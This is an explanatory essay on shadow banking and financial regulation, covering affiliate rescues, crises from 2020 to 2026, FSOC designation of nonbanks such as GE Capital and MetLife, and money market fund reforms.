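Cetorelli and Kundu simulated such rescues using balance sheets from early 2013. Every affiliate loses the same percentage of its assets, and the parent then restores each one's equity to at least 40% of assets. The cost is measured against the group's excess capital:

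| Loss on affiliates' assets | Cost for the average group | Cost for a group at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.6% | 89.4% |
| 5% | 17.9% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 23.9% | 128.6% |

A 5% loss would use up all the excess capital in about 4% of groups. The researchers conclude that the expected cost of rescues offsets about 8% of the bank's gain in capital in a typical group and about 71% in the most exposed groups. On these figures, most banks kept nearly all of their gain.

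The results depend heavily on the 40% target. Raising the loss from 1% to 5% adds only about 2 points to the average cost, so most of the cost comes from affiliates that had less than 40% equity before they lost anything. A consumer lender with 20% equity, twice as much as a typical bank, would count as needing a rescue. A parent could also let an affiliate fail instead of rescuing it. The 40% target and the assumption of a rescue make the test harsh, but using 2013 balance sheets makes it more lenient because they predate the transfers that weakened the affiliates.

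Affiliates can also help a bank in trouble. When the market for conduits' commercial paper froze in 2007, banks that had sponsored conduits and belonged to groups with large affiliates borrowed heavily from those affiliates. Cetorelli and Prazad estimate that this support totaled about $696 billion and reduced the banks' emergency borrowing from public lenders by $176 billion. An affiliate that has transferred much of its equity to the bank may find it harder to raise cash for it in the next crisis.

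Banks that lend to independent nonbanks also keep some of the risk. Albuquerque and colleagues found that after a tightening, poorly capitalized banks cut lending to ordinary companies by about 2.1% but lending to nonbanks by only 0.4%. This agrees with the US evidence that a bank lending to private credit funds bears less risk than if it made the funds' loans itself, but more than if it left the business.

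### Can shadow banking grow while the system gets safer?

None of these studies measures the total risk in the financial system. That requires a model in which banks, shadow banks, savers and borrowers all respond to a new rule. Begenau and Landvoigt built one with regulated and unregulated banks in *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System* (2021). In their model, a higher capital requirement expands shadow banking but still makes the financial system safer.

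Requiring banks to fund more of their lending with equity has two opposing effects on the safety of the financial system. One makes the system riskier by making it cheaper for shadow banks to borrow. Households value debt that they can use like cash. Insured bank deposits serve this purpose best, and shadow banks' debt serves it less well because it can default. When banks use more equity, they supply fewer deposits. Cash-like debt becomes scarcer, so households accept a lower return on all of it, including shadow banks' debt. Shadow banks respond to the lower borrowing cost by growing and taking on more debt relative to their equity.

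The other effect comes from deposit insurance. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets that will be worth either $112 or $90 with equal probability, and deposits pay no interest.

| | $4 of equity | $12 of equity |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to depositors | $96 | $88 |
| Shareholders receive if assets do well | $16 | $24 |
| Shareholders receive if assets do badly | $0 | $2 |
| Shareholders' average gain on what they put in | $4 | $1 |
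| Insurer's average loss | $3 | $0 |

With little equity, shareholders gain an extra $3 on average at the insurer's expense. This subsidy lets a bank charge borrowers less, so competing shadow banks have to accept thin profits or take bigger risks. A higher capital requirement removes the subsidy, so banks stop gambling with the insurer's money and shadow banks come under less pressure to gamble too. Using figures chosen to match US data, Begenau and Landvoigt find that this improvement outweighs the growth in shadow banks' debt.

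The best capital requirement in the model is about 16%, twice the Basel minimum of 8%. An earlier version, summarized in Stanford GSB's *WFA Award for Best Paper on Financial Institutions*, put it at about 17%. Both figures depend on two things that are hard to measure, how much households value cash-like debt and how well shadow banks' debt can replace deposits, so neither is a reliable target.

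In Plantin's model, a stricter rule can increase total risk because banks secretly sell their risk through shadow banks. In Begenau and Landvoigt's model, shadow banks are competitors with their own equity at stake. The second model's result therefore seems to apply better to private credit funds or independent mortgage companies than to the conduits of 2007 or to nonbanks that share a holding company with a bank.

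In another model, from *Shadow Banking and Regulation*, a bank that sells loans to shadow banks frees up capital for other useful investments, but it has less reason to check its borrowers carefully, so the quality of its loans can fall. Whether shadow banking helps or harms on balance depends on which effect is larger.

### The rush for cash in March 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic has been the largest test of the new arrangement since Basel III. Companies drew hundreds of billions of dollars from bank credit lines within weeks, and the banks met the demand. They had more capital and liquid assets than in 2007, but much of the cash also came back to them as deposits, and governments supported many of their borrowers. Nobody knows how well the banks would have coped without this help.

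Outside banks, prime money market funds suffered another run, and even the market for US government bonds stopped working normally. One source of trouble was a trade in which hedge funds profit from small differences between the price of a Treasury bond and the price of a futures contract, an agreement to deliver the bond on a later date. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds, sells futures against them, and expects to make $100,000 over three months after borrowing costs. To make this worthwhile, it borrows $99 million overnight through repo and puts in $1 million of its own, for an expected return of 10% in three months.

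Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds and has sold futures on the same amount. If both prices rise by 1%, the fund breaks even overall, but it must pay its $1 million loss on the futures in cash that day and can't collect its $1 million gain on the bonds until it sells them. In March 2020, futures prices moved sharply, exchanges demanded more cash as security, and many funds sold their bonds to exit the trade. Foreign investors and bond mutual funds were also selling, probably in larger amounts.

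Bank rules may have helped push this trade into hedge funds. Under the 5% leverage ratio that then applied to the parent companies of the largest US banks, $100 million of Treasury bonds needed $5 million of capital, so a gain of $100,000 was a return of only 2% on that capital. The same rule made it expensive for banks' securities dealers to buy bonds when other investors wanted to sell. The Federal Reserve evidently thought this mattered, because on April 1 it excluded Treasury bonds from that ratio for a year. By then it was already buying the bonds itself, about $1 trillion of them in roughly a month.

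This episode counts against the idea that moving risk out of banks ends the need for public support. It is weaker evidence about whether the system was more dangerous than before 2008, because a sudden worldwide shutdown would have put pressure on any financial system, and a weakly capitalized banking system might have made that pressure much worse.

### The UK gilt crisis of 2022

In September 2022, the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts, and yields on long-dated gilts (British government bonds) rose by more than a percentage point within days. Bond prices fall when yields rise. Many pension schemes had invested in funds that borrowed to buy gilts, so the fall in prices caused them large losses.

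Suppose such a fund uses £30 million from pension schemes and £70 million of repo borrowing to buy £100 million of long-dated gilts. If the gilts lose 18% of their value, they are worth £82 million and the fund still owes £70 million, so the schemes' £30 million has shrunk to £12 million. To restore its original ratio of debt to assets, the fund has to sell £42 million of gilts to repay debt or collect more cash from the schemes. The schemes could not pay quickly enough, and many funds sold at once, which pushed prices down further and led to more sales.

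The Bank of England stopped this by promising to buy gilts for a limited time. It bought £19.3 billion of gilts and had sold them at a profit by January 2023. Much like the sound bank in Diamond's example, most pension schemes had run short of cash but were still solvent, because higher yields also reduced the value of the pensions they owed.

Stricter bank rules were not an obvious cause of this crisis. Pension schemes borrowed to match their long-term promises to pensioners without giving up other investments, and no bank had previously done this for them. Banks had lent the funds much of the money but came through without serious losses. That is consistent with banks having become safer, but the central bank's purchases protected the banks as well as the funds.

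### The bank failures of 2023

The largest failures of these years were at banks. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, and regulators closed it the next day. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money. The US government protected all depositors anyway. On March 19, UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse, a much larger Swiss bank, with support from the Swiss state.

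One can blame Silicon Valley Bank's failure on rules that were too weak. US regulators had loosened them for banks of its size in 2019, so it did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) and could leave most of the losses on its bonds out of its capital ratio. But Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements until shortly before its rescue. More capital makes a run less likely but does not rule it out. Neither failure had much to do with lending moving to nonbanks.

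### First Brands, Tricolor and private credit

The bankruptcies of two American companies in September 2025 raised doubts about lending standards outside banks. Tricolor sold used cars and lent to buyers with weak credit. First Brands made car parts and owed more than $10 billion, much of it to investment funds and securitization vehicles. Creditors alleged that each company had pledged the same assets to more than one lender.

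Tricolor was a nonbank lender, but banks provided much of its funding through warehouse lines. JPMorgan lost about $170 million on it, roughly 1% of the bank's profit for the quarter, which was easy to absorb. If the allegations are right, banks missed fraud at Tricolor just as funds missed it at First Brands, so these failures are poor evidence that nonbanks are more careless than banks. Tricolor's failure does show how a nonbank's losses can reach a bank that made none of the underlying loans. Two bankruptcies involving alleged fraud are not evidence of how private credit would perform in a recession.

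Private credit came under wider strain in 2026, when investors in some funds asked for their money back and the funds limited withdrawals. Many funds sold to individual investors promise to buy back only about 5% of their shares each quarter. If investors together ask to sell 10%, each can sell half of what they asked to and has to wait to sell the rest.

This limit protects the fund from having to sell loans cheaply, so a run can't destroy it in a few days as it can a bank. But an investor who expects to receive only half of what they request has a reason to ask for twice as much, so requests can keep growing even when the loans are sound. The fund may also stop making new loans while it pays people out, which would hurt borrowers who can't get loans elsewhere. By November 2026, withdrawals from business development companies still exceeded new money and the limits remained in place, according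 to *美联储重磅报告* (樊 2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's latest stability report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. So far the losses have fallen mainly on the funds' investors, who, unlike bank depositors, had agreed to bear them.

### What central banks thought in November 2026

Three central banks published stability reports in November 2026. All of them judged banks to be strong and were more worried about nonbanks.

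The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) found that the UK financial system had been resilient through months of rising bond yields, war in the Middle East and large swings in the shares of AI companies, and that problems in one market had seldom spread to others. Hedge funds seem to have added to a rise in French government bond yields by cutting their borrowing and selling bonds, but the gilt market kept working well. Hedge funds' net repo borrowing against gilts had declined somewhat since July but was still high by past standards. The Bank warned that in a severe crisis these funds could disrupt markets and pass losses back to the banks that finance them. It also still regarded private credit as a weak point.

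The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) partly credited the post-2008 reforms for how well euro area banks had handled past shocks. It said banks had plenty of capital and liquid assets and only modest direct exposure to a fall in the value of AI-related assets, but could lose money through their close links with nonbanks, some of which had invested more heavily in those assets. The ECB wants rules for nonbanks that take account of risks to the whole financial system, not only to each fund's investors.

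In the United States, the Federal Reserve reported that banks' capital ratios were near historical highs, though banks still had large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets, the kind that brought down Silicon Valley Bank. 樊 reports that hedge funds' leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for most of it. A year earlier, the Federal Reserve's *November 2025 Financial Stability Report Overview* (2025) had already described several years of steady growth in this leverage, including in trades involving Treasury bonds. The system faced a minor test in the spring of 2026, when trading conditions worsened briefly and then recovered, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026).

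Money market funds were a more encouraging case, because they kept growing mostly through funds that buy government debt, which have been the least prone to runs. Banks' links to other nonbanks are harder to assess. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest US banking groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies and vehicles that finance advanced computing, including private credit vehicles. That total also covers large technology firms and utilities, so only part of it is lending to shadow banks.

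All three institutions helped write the rules they are judging, so they have an interest in finding that the rules worked. Their reports also can't show how banks would have done under the old requirements. Their concern about hedge funds is more credible, because it amounts to admitting that a market they had to rescue in 2020 now depends on even more borrowed money.

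## How have regulators brought more firms and vehicles under bank-style rules?

After the 2008 crisis, regulators made banks count many of their vehicles as part of the bank, and Congress let a council of US regulators put large nonbanks under Federal Reserve supervision. Both are entity-based rules, which apply to a firm because of its type or size. Counting the vehicles ended most of the capital saving that had attracted banks to conduits. The council has designated only four nonbanks. None of them still had the designation by late 2018, and the council has added none since.

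### Putting vehicles back on the balance sheet

Before 2010, a US bank could keep a conduit off its books by selling an outside investor a note that absorbed the conduit's small expected loss. The board that sets US accounting standards ended this with two standards issued in June 2009, which took effect for most banks on January 1, 2010.

The accounting standard FAS 166 abolished a category of supposedly passive securitization vehicles that nobody had to consolidate, or include in their own accounts. FAS 167 replaced the calculation of expected losses with a test of control. A bank must consolidate a vehicle if it directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and could also bear significant losses or receive significant gains. A sponsor that chooses a conduit's assets and promises to repay its lenders meets both conditions, whoever owns the note that absorbs the first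 losses. On the day the standards took effect, Citigroup added $137 billion of assets to its balance sheet, much of it credit card loans it had securitized, and its core capital ratio fell by about 1.4 percentage points.

Capital requirements depend on regulators as well as accounting standards. After 2005, European banks put many conduits on their balance sheets, but regulators kept the lighter capital treatment. US agencies had done the same through an exemption in 2004. When banks asked for relief again in 2009, the US agencies refused, ended the exemption and gave banks up to a year to adjust. They also reserved the power to demand capital for a vehicle that accounting rules left off the balance sheet. The capital a bank needed for a conduit with $100 of ordinary business loans rose from $0.80 to $8, the same as if the bank had kept the loans itself.

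Banks also guarantee vehicles that they don't control and therefore don't consolidate. The Basel Committee raised the capital requirement for these guarantees in steps. The table assumes loans with a 100% risk weight and an 8% requirement.

| Rule | Share of a short-term liquidity guarantee that counts | Capital for a $100 guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I, 1988 | 0% | $0 |
| US rule, 2004 | 10% | $0.80 |
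| Basel II, 2004 | 20% | $1.60 |
| Basel revisions, 2009 | 50% | $4.00 |
| Basel revisions, 2014 | 100% | $8.00 |

The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) added a separate cost. Under it, banks must assume that conduits will draw all the cash promised to them, so a bank that guarantees $100 of paper due within a month may also need to hold $100 of liquid assets.

### What happened to the conduits

Asset-backed commercial paper in the United States fell from $1.3 trillion in July 2007 to roughly $250 billion by the mid-2010s. Structured investment vehicles, whose sponsors had guaranteed only part of their debt, had disappeared by the end of 2008.

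The market had already lost more than half its value when the exemption ended in 2010, because investors had stopped trusting the paper. Better evidence that the rules had an effect is that the market stayed small after the economy recovered. By contrast, growth had paused after Enron's bankruptcy but resumed as soon as the agencies granted the exemption. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2016 reform of money market funds also drove away some of the paper's main buyers.

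Banks still sponsor conduits, mostly to finance customers' unpaid invoices, car loans and similar assets, and they usually guarantee all the commercial paper these conduits issue. They do this without the capital saving they once got, so conduits must also have had some other use.

Consolidation brings a vehicle under bank rules only if a bank controls it. An independently managed private credit fund stays off the balance sheet of the bank that lends to it, and the bank's loan usually has a 20% risk weight. The rules therefore removed the advantage of sponsoring a vehicle but left an advantage in lending to an independent one.

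### Step-in risk

Banks sometimes rescue vehicles that they have no duty to rescue. In November 2007, HSBC announced that it would take on $45 billion of assets from two structured investment vehicles to protect their investors, although its contracts did not require it to. Several sponsors of money market funds also covered their funds' losses in 2008. The Basel Committee calls the danger that such rescues pose to a bank "step-in risk".

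Suppose a bank has $10 million of capital and $100 million of risk-weighted assets. A separate $20 million fund carries the bank's name but has no effect on its capital requirement. The fund's assets then lose $1 million in value, and the bank buys them for the original $20 million in cash to protect its reputation. The bank's capital falls to $9 million and its risk-weighted assets rise to $119 million, so its capital ratio drops from 10% to 7.6%.

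In 2015 the committee suggested making banks treat such vehicles as wholly or partly their own when calculating capital. The final guidance, in October 2017, was much weaker and set no automatic capital requirement. Banks must list the vehicles they might support, look for warning signs such as a shared brand or investors who expect help, estimate the cost and report to their supervisor.

Regulators held back because, if they made a bank hold capital for a vehicle it had never promised to rescue, investors might conclude that it had made that promise. But the weaker guidance relies on banks to admit that they would rescue a vehicle, when admitting it might mean they have to hold more capital. It is hard to tell whether the guidance has had much effect, because banks and supervisors keep most of these assessments confidential.

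### The test for designating a nonbank

AIG, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers all caused wider trouble in 2008, and no regulator was effectively supervising the safety of any of these groups as a whole, according to the Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up of the heads of the financial regulators and chaired by the Treasury secretary. Section 113 of the act lets the council place a nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision if either of these is true:

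- Serious financial distress at the company could threaten US financial stability.
- The company's size, its links to other firms or the mix of its activities could threaten US financial stability.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a nonbank company only if two thirds of its voting members agree, including the Treasury secretary. At least 85% of the company's revenue or assets must be related to financial activities. The council must also consider ten factors, including the company's debt, reliance on short-term funding, importance as a lender and existing regulation. The Federal Reserve must then set capital, liquidity and risk management requirements for the designated company.

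In 2012 the council published guidance on how it would choose firms. It would first screen for companies with at least $50 billion of assets that also met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It would then assess whether a company's distress might spread by causing losses for its lenders, forcing it to sell assets quickly and push down prices, or depriving customers of a service that nobody else could provide.

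| Company | Business | Designated | Designation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017, by council vote |
| GE Capital | Lending and leasing | July 2013 | June 2016, by council vote |
| Prudential | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018, by council vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016, by court ruling |

Of the four designated firms, only GE Capital was mainly a lender. The three insurers raised other concerns, such as the assets they might have to sell, so even at its peak, designation covered little of what most people mean by shadow banking.

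### How GE Capital escaped

GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric, was the largest issuer of commercial paper in the United States, with $43 billion outstanding at the end of 2012. Money market funds held much of it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) explained that it had designated GE Capital partly because the company's distress could push several of these funds below $1 a share and start a wider run on money market funds. GE Capital also lent to 57 million American consumers and more than 243,000 commercial customers.

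In April 2015, GE announced that it would sell most of the business. The council compared the company before and after the sales:

| | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| Long-term debt | $269 billion | $159 billion |
| Consumer and small-business lending in the US | Yes | None |

By the end of 2015, no money market fund owned GE Capital's commercial paper, and GE had guaranteed or taken over nearly all of the company's remaining debt. The Financial Stability Oversight Council lifted GE Capital's designation as systemically important in June 2016. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process", according to the Treasury Department.

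The label was probably one of several reasons GE withdrew, and it seems to have influenced how thoroughly the company did so. GE gave four other reasons: the market had changed for large finance companies without deposits, other owners would value the assets more, prices were good, and GE wanted a finance arm that served its industrial customers. It had begun selling assets in 2013. But from early 2015 GE met the regulators' staff regularly to discuss how its plans would reduce the risks it posed, and it formally asked for release once most of the sales were complete.

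Designating GE Capital moved some of its lending into banks and some to other nonbanks. Of the roughly $272 billion in assets the company shed, $87 billion was in Synchrony, a credit card lender that remained under Federal Reserve supervision. Wells Fargo bought a large part of the commercial lending business, and Goldman Sachs's bank took over the online deposits. But Canada's public pension investor bought Antares, which lends to companies owned by private equity firms and is now a large private credit manager.

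### MetLife's victory in court

MetLife instead challenged its designation in court. The council had told the insurer in July 2013 that it was under review, met its representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it before voting 9–1 for designation in December 2014.

Judge Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, rejected MetLife's claim that its foreign business made it ineligible. But she canceled the designation for three reasons:

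1. The 2012 guidance treated debt, short-term funding and weak regulation as signs of how vulnerable a company was to distress. The council had assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered only the consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach.
2. The guidance defined a threat as something severe enough to do significant damage to the economy. The council added up what other firms had at stake without estimating what they would lose. For instance, it wrote that the holders of $30.6 billion of MetLife-backed securities "could sustain losses", but not how large the losses might be. It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral.
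3. The council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge thought this unreasonable, partly because heavy costs could make the company weaker.

The court did not find that MetLife was safe. Its first two reasons were that the council had not followed its own guidance, which the council could have fixed by openly changing the guidance, but the question of cost is harder to settle. In a brief for the appeal, the Constitutional Accountability Center (2017) argued that the legal test is whether a company's distress would be dangerous, not how likely it is, and that the law doesn't list the cost to the company among the factors. The appeals court never ruled, because the government dropped the case in January 2018.

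The value of designating a firm depends heavily on how likely its distress is. Suppose MetLife's distress would cost the economy $200 billion and designation would halve the chance of it. Designation would save an average of $1 billion a year if that chance were otherwise 1% a year, but only $100 million if it were 0.1%. A cost of $300 million a year would be worth paying in the first case but not the second, yet nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk at a company that has never failed. AIG still had a double-A credit rating the day before the downgrades that led to its rescue in September 2008. Requiring precise probabilities could therefore stop regulators from designating the firms that worry them most, those whose failure would be unlikely but very expensive.

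The judge's objection that the council didn't quantify losses is stronger. The council could have estimated a range of losses for MetLife's lenders without knowing how likely MetLife was to become distressed, much as bank stress tests do.

### Changes to the guidance since 2019

After the remaining insurers left the list, the council rewrote its guidance in 2019. It committed to deal with risky activities first, through existing regulators, and to designate individual firms only if that failed. It also committed to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely a company was to get into distress. In 2023, under a different administration, the council removed all three commitments to make designation easier.

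The Financial Stability Oversight Council still designated no firms. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although it was supposed to meet quarterly. The council explained that it had not selected any company for the committee to consider. Most of that period fell under the 2019 guidance, but the council added no firm under the easier rules either, so the wording of the guidance can't be the only obstacle.

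In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose a return to the 2019 approach. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), would restore the three commitments and require a threat of "severe damage" to the economy, a stricter standard than in 2023. The council would also tell a company under review how it could avoid designation, and would treat rules that hold back economic growth as a possible risk to financial stability. The council concedes that failures are unpredictable, so it would not have to find that a company was likely to fall into distress, but it would have to include that likelihood when estimating the benefits of designation.

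In July 2026 the council was still working on the final text, according to the Treasury Department (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), the official account of the council's September 29 meeting, mentions votes only on the budget and earlier minutes. As of that meeting, the 2023 guidance remained in force, no nonbank was designated under section 113, and the council had announced plans to make designation harder.

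International regulators have also retreated. In 2013, the Financial Stability Board began listing insurers it considered important to the global financial system. It abandoned the list in 2022 in favor of monitoring risks across the industry.

### Do thresholds encourage firms to stay just below them?

The original Dodd-Frank Act applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion of assets, even though a bank with $49 billion is hardly safer than one with $51 billion. New York Community Bank sold loans for several years to stay just under the threshold.

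GE Capital also changed its business to escape the rules, but it did so by giving up the short-term funding that had made it dangerous. Whether avoidance is harmful depends on what a firm has to change. If the threshold is total assets, a firm can split in two or stop growing at an arbitrary size. If regulators look at how likely a firm's lenders are to run, the changes it makes to avoid the label may achieve most of what regulation would. The council's broad list of factors helped here, though it also gave MetLife more to challenge. The Bipartisan Policy Center called GE's path "radical surgery" and asked whether a firm could win release with less drastic changes. AIG did. It had shrunk considerably but was still a large insurer, and three members of the council voted against its release.

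### Is designation too slow?

The record supports this objection. MetLife's review took 17 months, and the Federal Reserve had set no specific standards for the company when the council designated it. The Federal Reserve issued standards for GE Capital in July 2015 (Federal Reserve 2015), two years after designation and three months after GE had decided to sell most of the business. The three insurers faced examinations and had to plan for their own failure, but the Federal Reserve never finished capital requirements, the main bank-style rule, for them while they were designated.

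Judging firms one at a time exposes regulators to legal challenges. Since 2021, the European Union has instead generally required securities dealers with more than €30 billion of assets to get a banking license and follow bank rules. A fixed threshold leaves much less to dispute in court, but it gives a dealer with €29 billion of assets a strong reason not to grow.

Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned instead in a December 2025 statement that an activist council could use designation against companies it disliked (*SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). The law gives the council wide discretion, but the council made four designations in its first sixteen years and a court overturned one of them, so there is more evidence of underuse than of abuse.

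### Does the label imply a rescue?

Investors might read an official list of dangerous firms as a list of firms the government would save. They would then lend to those firms at lower interest rates, which would give the firms an advantage over competitors and a reason to take risks.

The companies did not act as if the label were valuable. Prudential complained of an "unbalanced playing field" when AIG left the list, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Lifts Systemic Risk Tag on Slimmed-Down AIG* (2017). MetLife sued to lose the label, and its shares rose about 5% on the day it won. The rise suggests that shareholders expected the label's costs to exceed any benefit from cheaper borrowing, though creditors could still have expected a rescue.

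The government rescued AIG and money market funds in 2008 even though it had not designated them. Investors can expect help for any firm whose failure seems too damaging to allow, whether or not it is designated, and a designated firm at least has to meet stricter rules in return. Prudential's complaint about fairness is more convincing. Once AIG and MetLife were no longer designated, Prudential faced rules that its closest rivals did not, which is the same kind of gap that moves lending out of banks.

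### Firms too small to designate

Designating individual firms can't do much when many smaller firms take the same risk. The 164 business development companies at the end of 2024 averaged under $3 billion in assets, although the largest would meet the council's old $50 billion threshold. The sales that disrupted the US Treasury market in 2020 and the gilt market in 2022 also came from many separate investors, so putting one of them under the Federal Reserve or the Bank of England would have changed very little. A regulator could designate dozens of them, but the four attempts in the United States make it hard to imagine the process working on that scale.

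## How have regulators set rules for activities, whoever carries them out?

Regulators have also written rules for particular products and transactions, which apply even when many small firms take the same risk. US money market funds provide the longest record. About $1 trillion left the funds most prone to runs before stricter rules took effect in 2016. But one of those rules, which let funds block withdrawals, probably sped up the run of March 2020. Rules on securitization, margins and loan funds have had smaller effects so far, partly because of exemptions and delays.

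### Same activity, same risk, same regulation

Officials often sum up the case for these rules as "same activity, same risk, same regulation". *Regulating fintech*, a 2021 speech from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that this would replace rules tied to a firm's license with rules tied to what the firm does. If banks could lend home buyers no more than 90% of a home's price, finance companies would face the same limit. A borrower who wanted a larger loan would gain nothing by leaving the bank, so the limit would not push lending out of banks.

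However, the danger often comes from how a lender funds a loan. Suppose a bank and a fund each lend $10 million to the same company for five years. The bank uses deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, and the fund uses money that investors have committed for ten years. If the company stops paying, both lenders lose the same amount, but only the bank can suffer a run. A rule that treated both loans the same would be too weak for the bank or needlessly strict for the fund.

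Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, classify rules by what they constrain. A limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value is activity-based because it constrains one activity. A capital requirement is entity-based because it constrains a combination of activities within one firm, in this case a bank's funding and lending. They argue that bank-like risks usually need entity-based rules, because heavy borrowing and promises of quick withdrawal are dangerous only in combination with what the firm owns. They also argue that activity-based rules need not treat all competitors alike, since regulators have good reason to be stricter with a firm that dominates a market. *Activities Are Not Enough!*, a book chapter on nonbank regulation, argues that activity-based rules without designation of individual firms would leave the system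 exposed to the risks of 2008.

By this classification, even the rule that a money market fund must hold a minimum of liquid assets is entity-based, because it depends on the fund's whole balance sheet. But the US rules for these funds apply to anyone who offers the product, including fund managers owned by banks, so they are a good test of regulating a bank-like product instead of a type of company.

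### Three sets of rules for money market funds

The SEC has revised its rules three times since the run of 2008. The table shows the main changes for prime funds. "Weekly liquid assets" are cash, government debt and other assets that turn into cash within a week.

| | 2010 rules | 2014 rules, in force from October 2016 | 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum daily and weekly liquid assets | 10% and 30% | 10% and 30% | 25% and 50% |
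| Share price | Fixed | Floating for institutional funds | Floating for institutional funds |
| Gates (blocks on withdrawals) | Only when closing the fund | Up to 10 business days if weekly liquid assets fall below 30% | Only when closing the fund |
| Withdrawal fees | No special fee | Up to 2% below the 30% level, and normally 1% below 10% | Required for institutional funds after heavy withdrawals, optional for others |

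The 2010 rules made the funds' investments safer but did not change what investors could do with their shares, and they caused no large withdrawals. The 2014 rules made prime funds less like bank deposits.

A floating price removes one reason to run. In the earlier example of a fund with 100 shares and $97 of assets, everyone gets 97 cents a share, whether they leave today or next week, as long as the fund can sell its assets at the prices it reports. Gates and fees were meant for cases in which it can't. A gate gives a panic time to pass, and a fee makes the investors who leave pay for the hurried sales.

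Government funds and prime funds for ordinary households could both keep the fixed price, but only the prime funds had to adopt the new gates and fees.

### Did $1 trillion move to government funds?

The figure is similar across several sources and dates. Between January and November 2016, prime and municipal funds lost $1.12 trillion and government funds gained $1.03 trillion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *New Money Market Fund Rules Working as Planned* (2017). Cipriani and La Spada (2017), in *Investors' Appetite for Money-Like Assets*, used the funds' monthly filings to show that prime funds shrank by $1.258 trillion, or 61%, from January 2015 to September 2017, while government funds grew by $1.235 trillion. About 60% of this shift happened between June and October 2016, just before the deadline.

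Not all of this money was moved by investors. In December 2015, for example, the fund manager Fidelity converted three prime funds worth $130 billion into government funds, which required no action from their investors. The Milken Institute's *Regulation Almost Destroyed Money Market Funds* also points out that no data trace individual dollars from one kind of fund to the other.

The rules were almost certainly the main cause. Investors in 2016 mostly stayed with the same company and chose the government funds closest to prime funds in risk and return, whereas frightened investors in 2008 had moved to the safest government funds, often at a different company. Cipriani and La Spada estimate that households wanted an extra 0.20 percentage points of yield to stay in prime funds, and institutions 0.28 points. Households moved a lot of money even though their share price stayed fixed, which suggests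 that they also disliked the possibility of gates and fees.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on what regulators wanted. Investors moved money from funds prone to runs into funds that had attracted cash in past crises, so the rules reduced the risk of runs partly by shrinking the riskier funds. But companies and banks lost a source of short-term loans, which some large banks replaced by borrowing from the Federal Home Loan Banks.

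The rules also left out private "liquidity funds", which invest much like money market funds but don't have to follow the same limits on risk. In September 2022 there were 79 of these funds, with $336 billion of assets, according to the SEC's latest rules, *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023). Their assets were small compared with the money that moved into government funds, so most investors evidently did not respond to the rules by looking for a less regulated substitute.

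### How gates may have hastened the run of March 2020

The floating price did not prevent a run in March 2020 that was roughly as severe as the one in 2008. Institutional prime funds open to the public lost about 30% of their assets, or $100 billion, between March 11 and 24. Retail prime funds lost 11% over three weeks. Government funds took in $838 billion that month.

A gate can encourage investors to withdraw before it is imposed. Suppose a fund has $100 million, including $40 million in weekly liquid assets, which it uses to pay departing investors. Once they have withdrawn a little over $14 million, liquid assets fall below 30% of what remains, and the fund may block further withdrawals. A company that needs its cash for wages on Friday has good reason to withdraw it on Monday, even if it thinks the fund's investments are sound. Funds had to publish their liquid assets every day, so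 investors could see how close a fund was to the limit.

Managers also had a reason to avoid using their liquid assets. If the same fund uses liquid assets to meet $10 million of withdrawals, their share of the fund falls from 40% to 33%. If it sells commercial paper instead, the share rises to 44%. *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress* found that managers mostly sold less liquid assets during the run. The 30% reserve was therefore least useful when funds most needed it, and the sales may have worsened the shortage of cash in the wider market.

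Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether investors were reacting to the limit in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*. They found that outflows accelerated as a fund's weekly liquid assets approached the 30% limit. During the crisis, a fund whose weekly liquid assets were one standard deviation lower lost about one extra percentage point of its assets per day, equal to a third of the average daily outflow.

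The gate rule itself seems to have contributed to the outflows. If investors had simply been leaving the funds with the least cash, daily liquid assets, which measure the cash a fund can raise overnight, should have mattered at least as much. They had no such effect, and the gate rule did not depend on them. Outflows also did not accelerate near 30% in 2008, before the rule existed.

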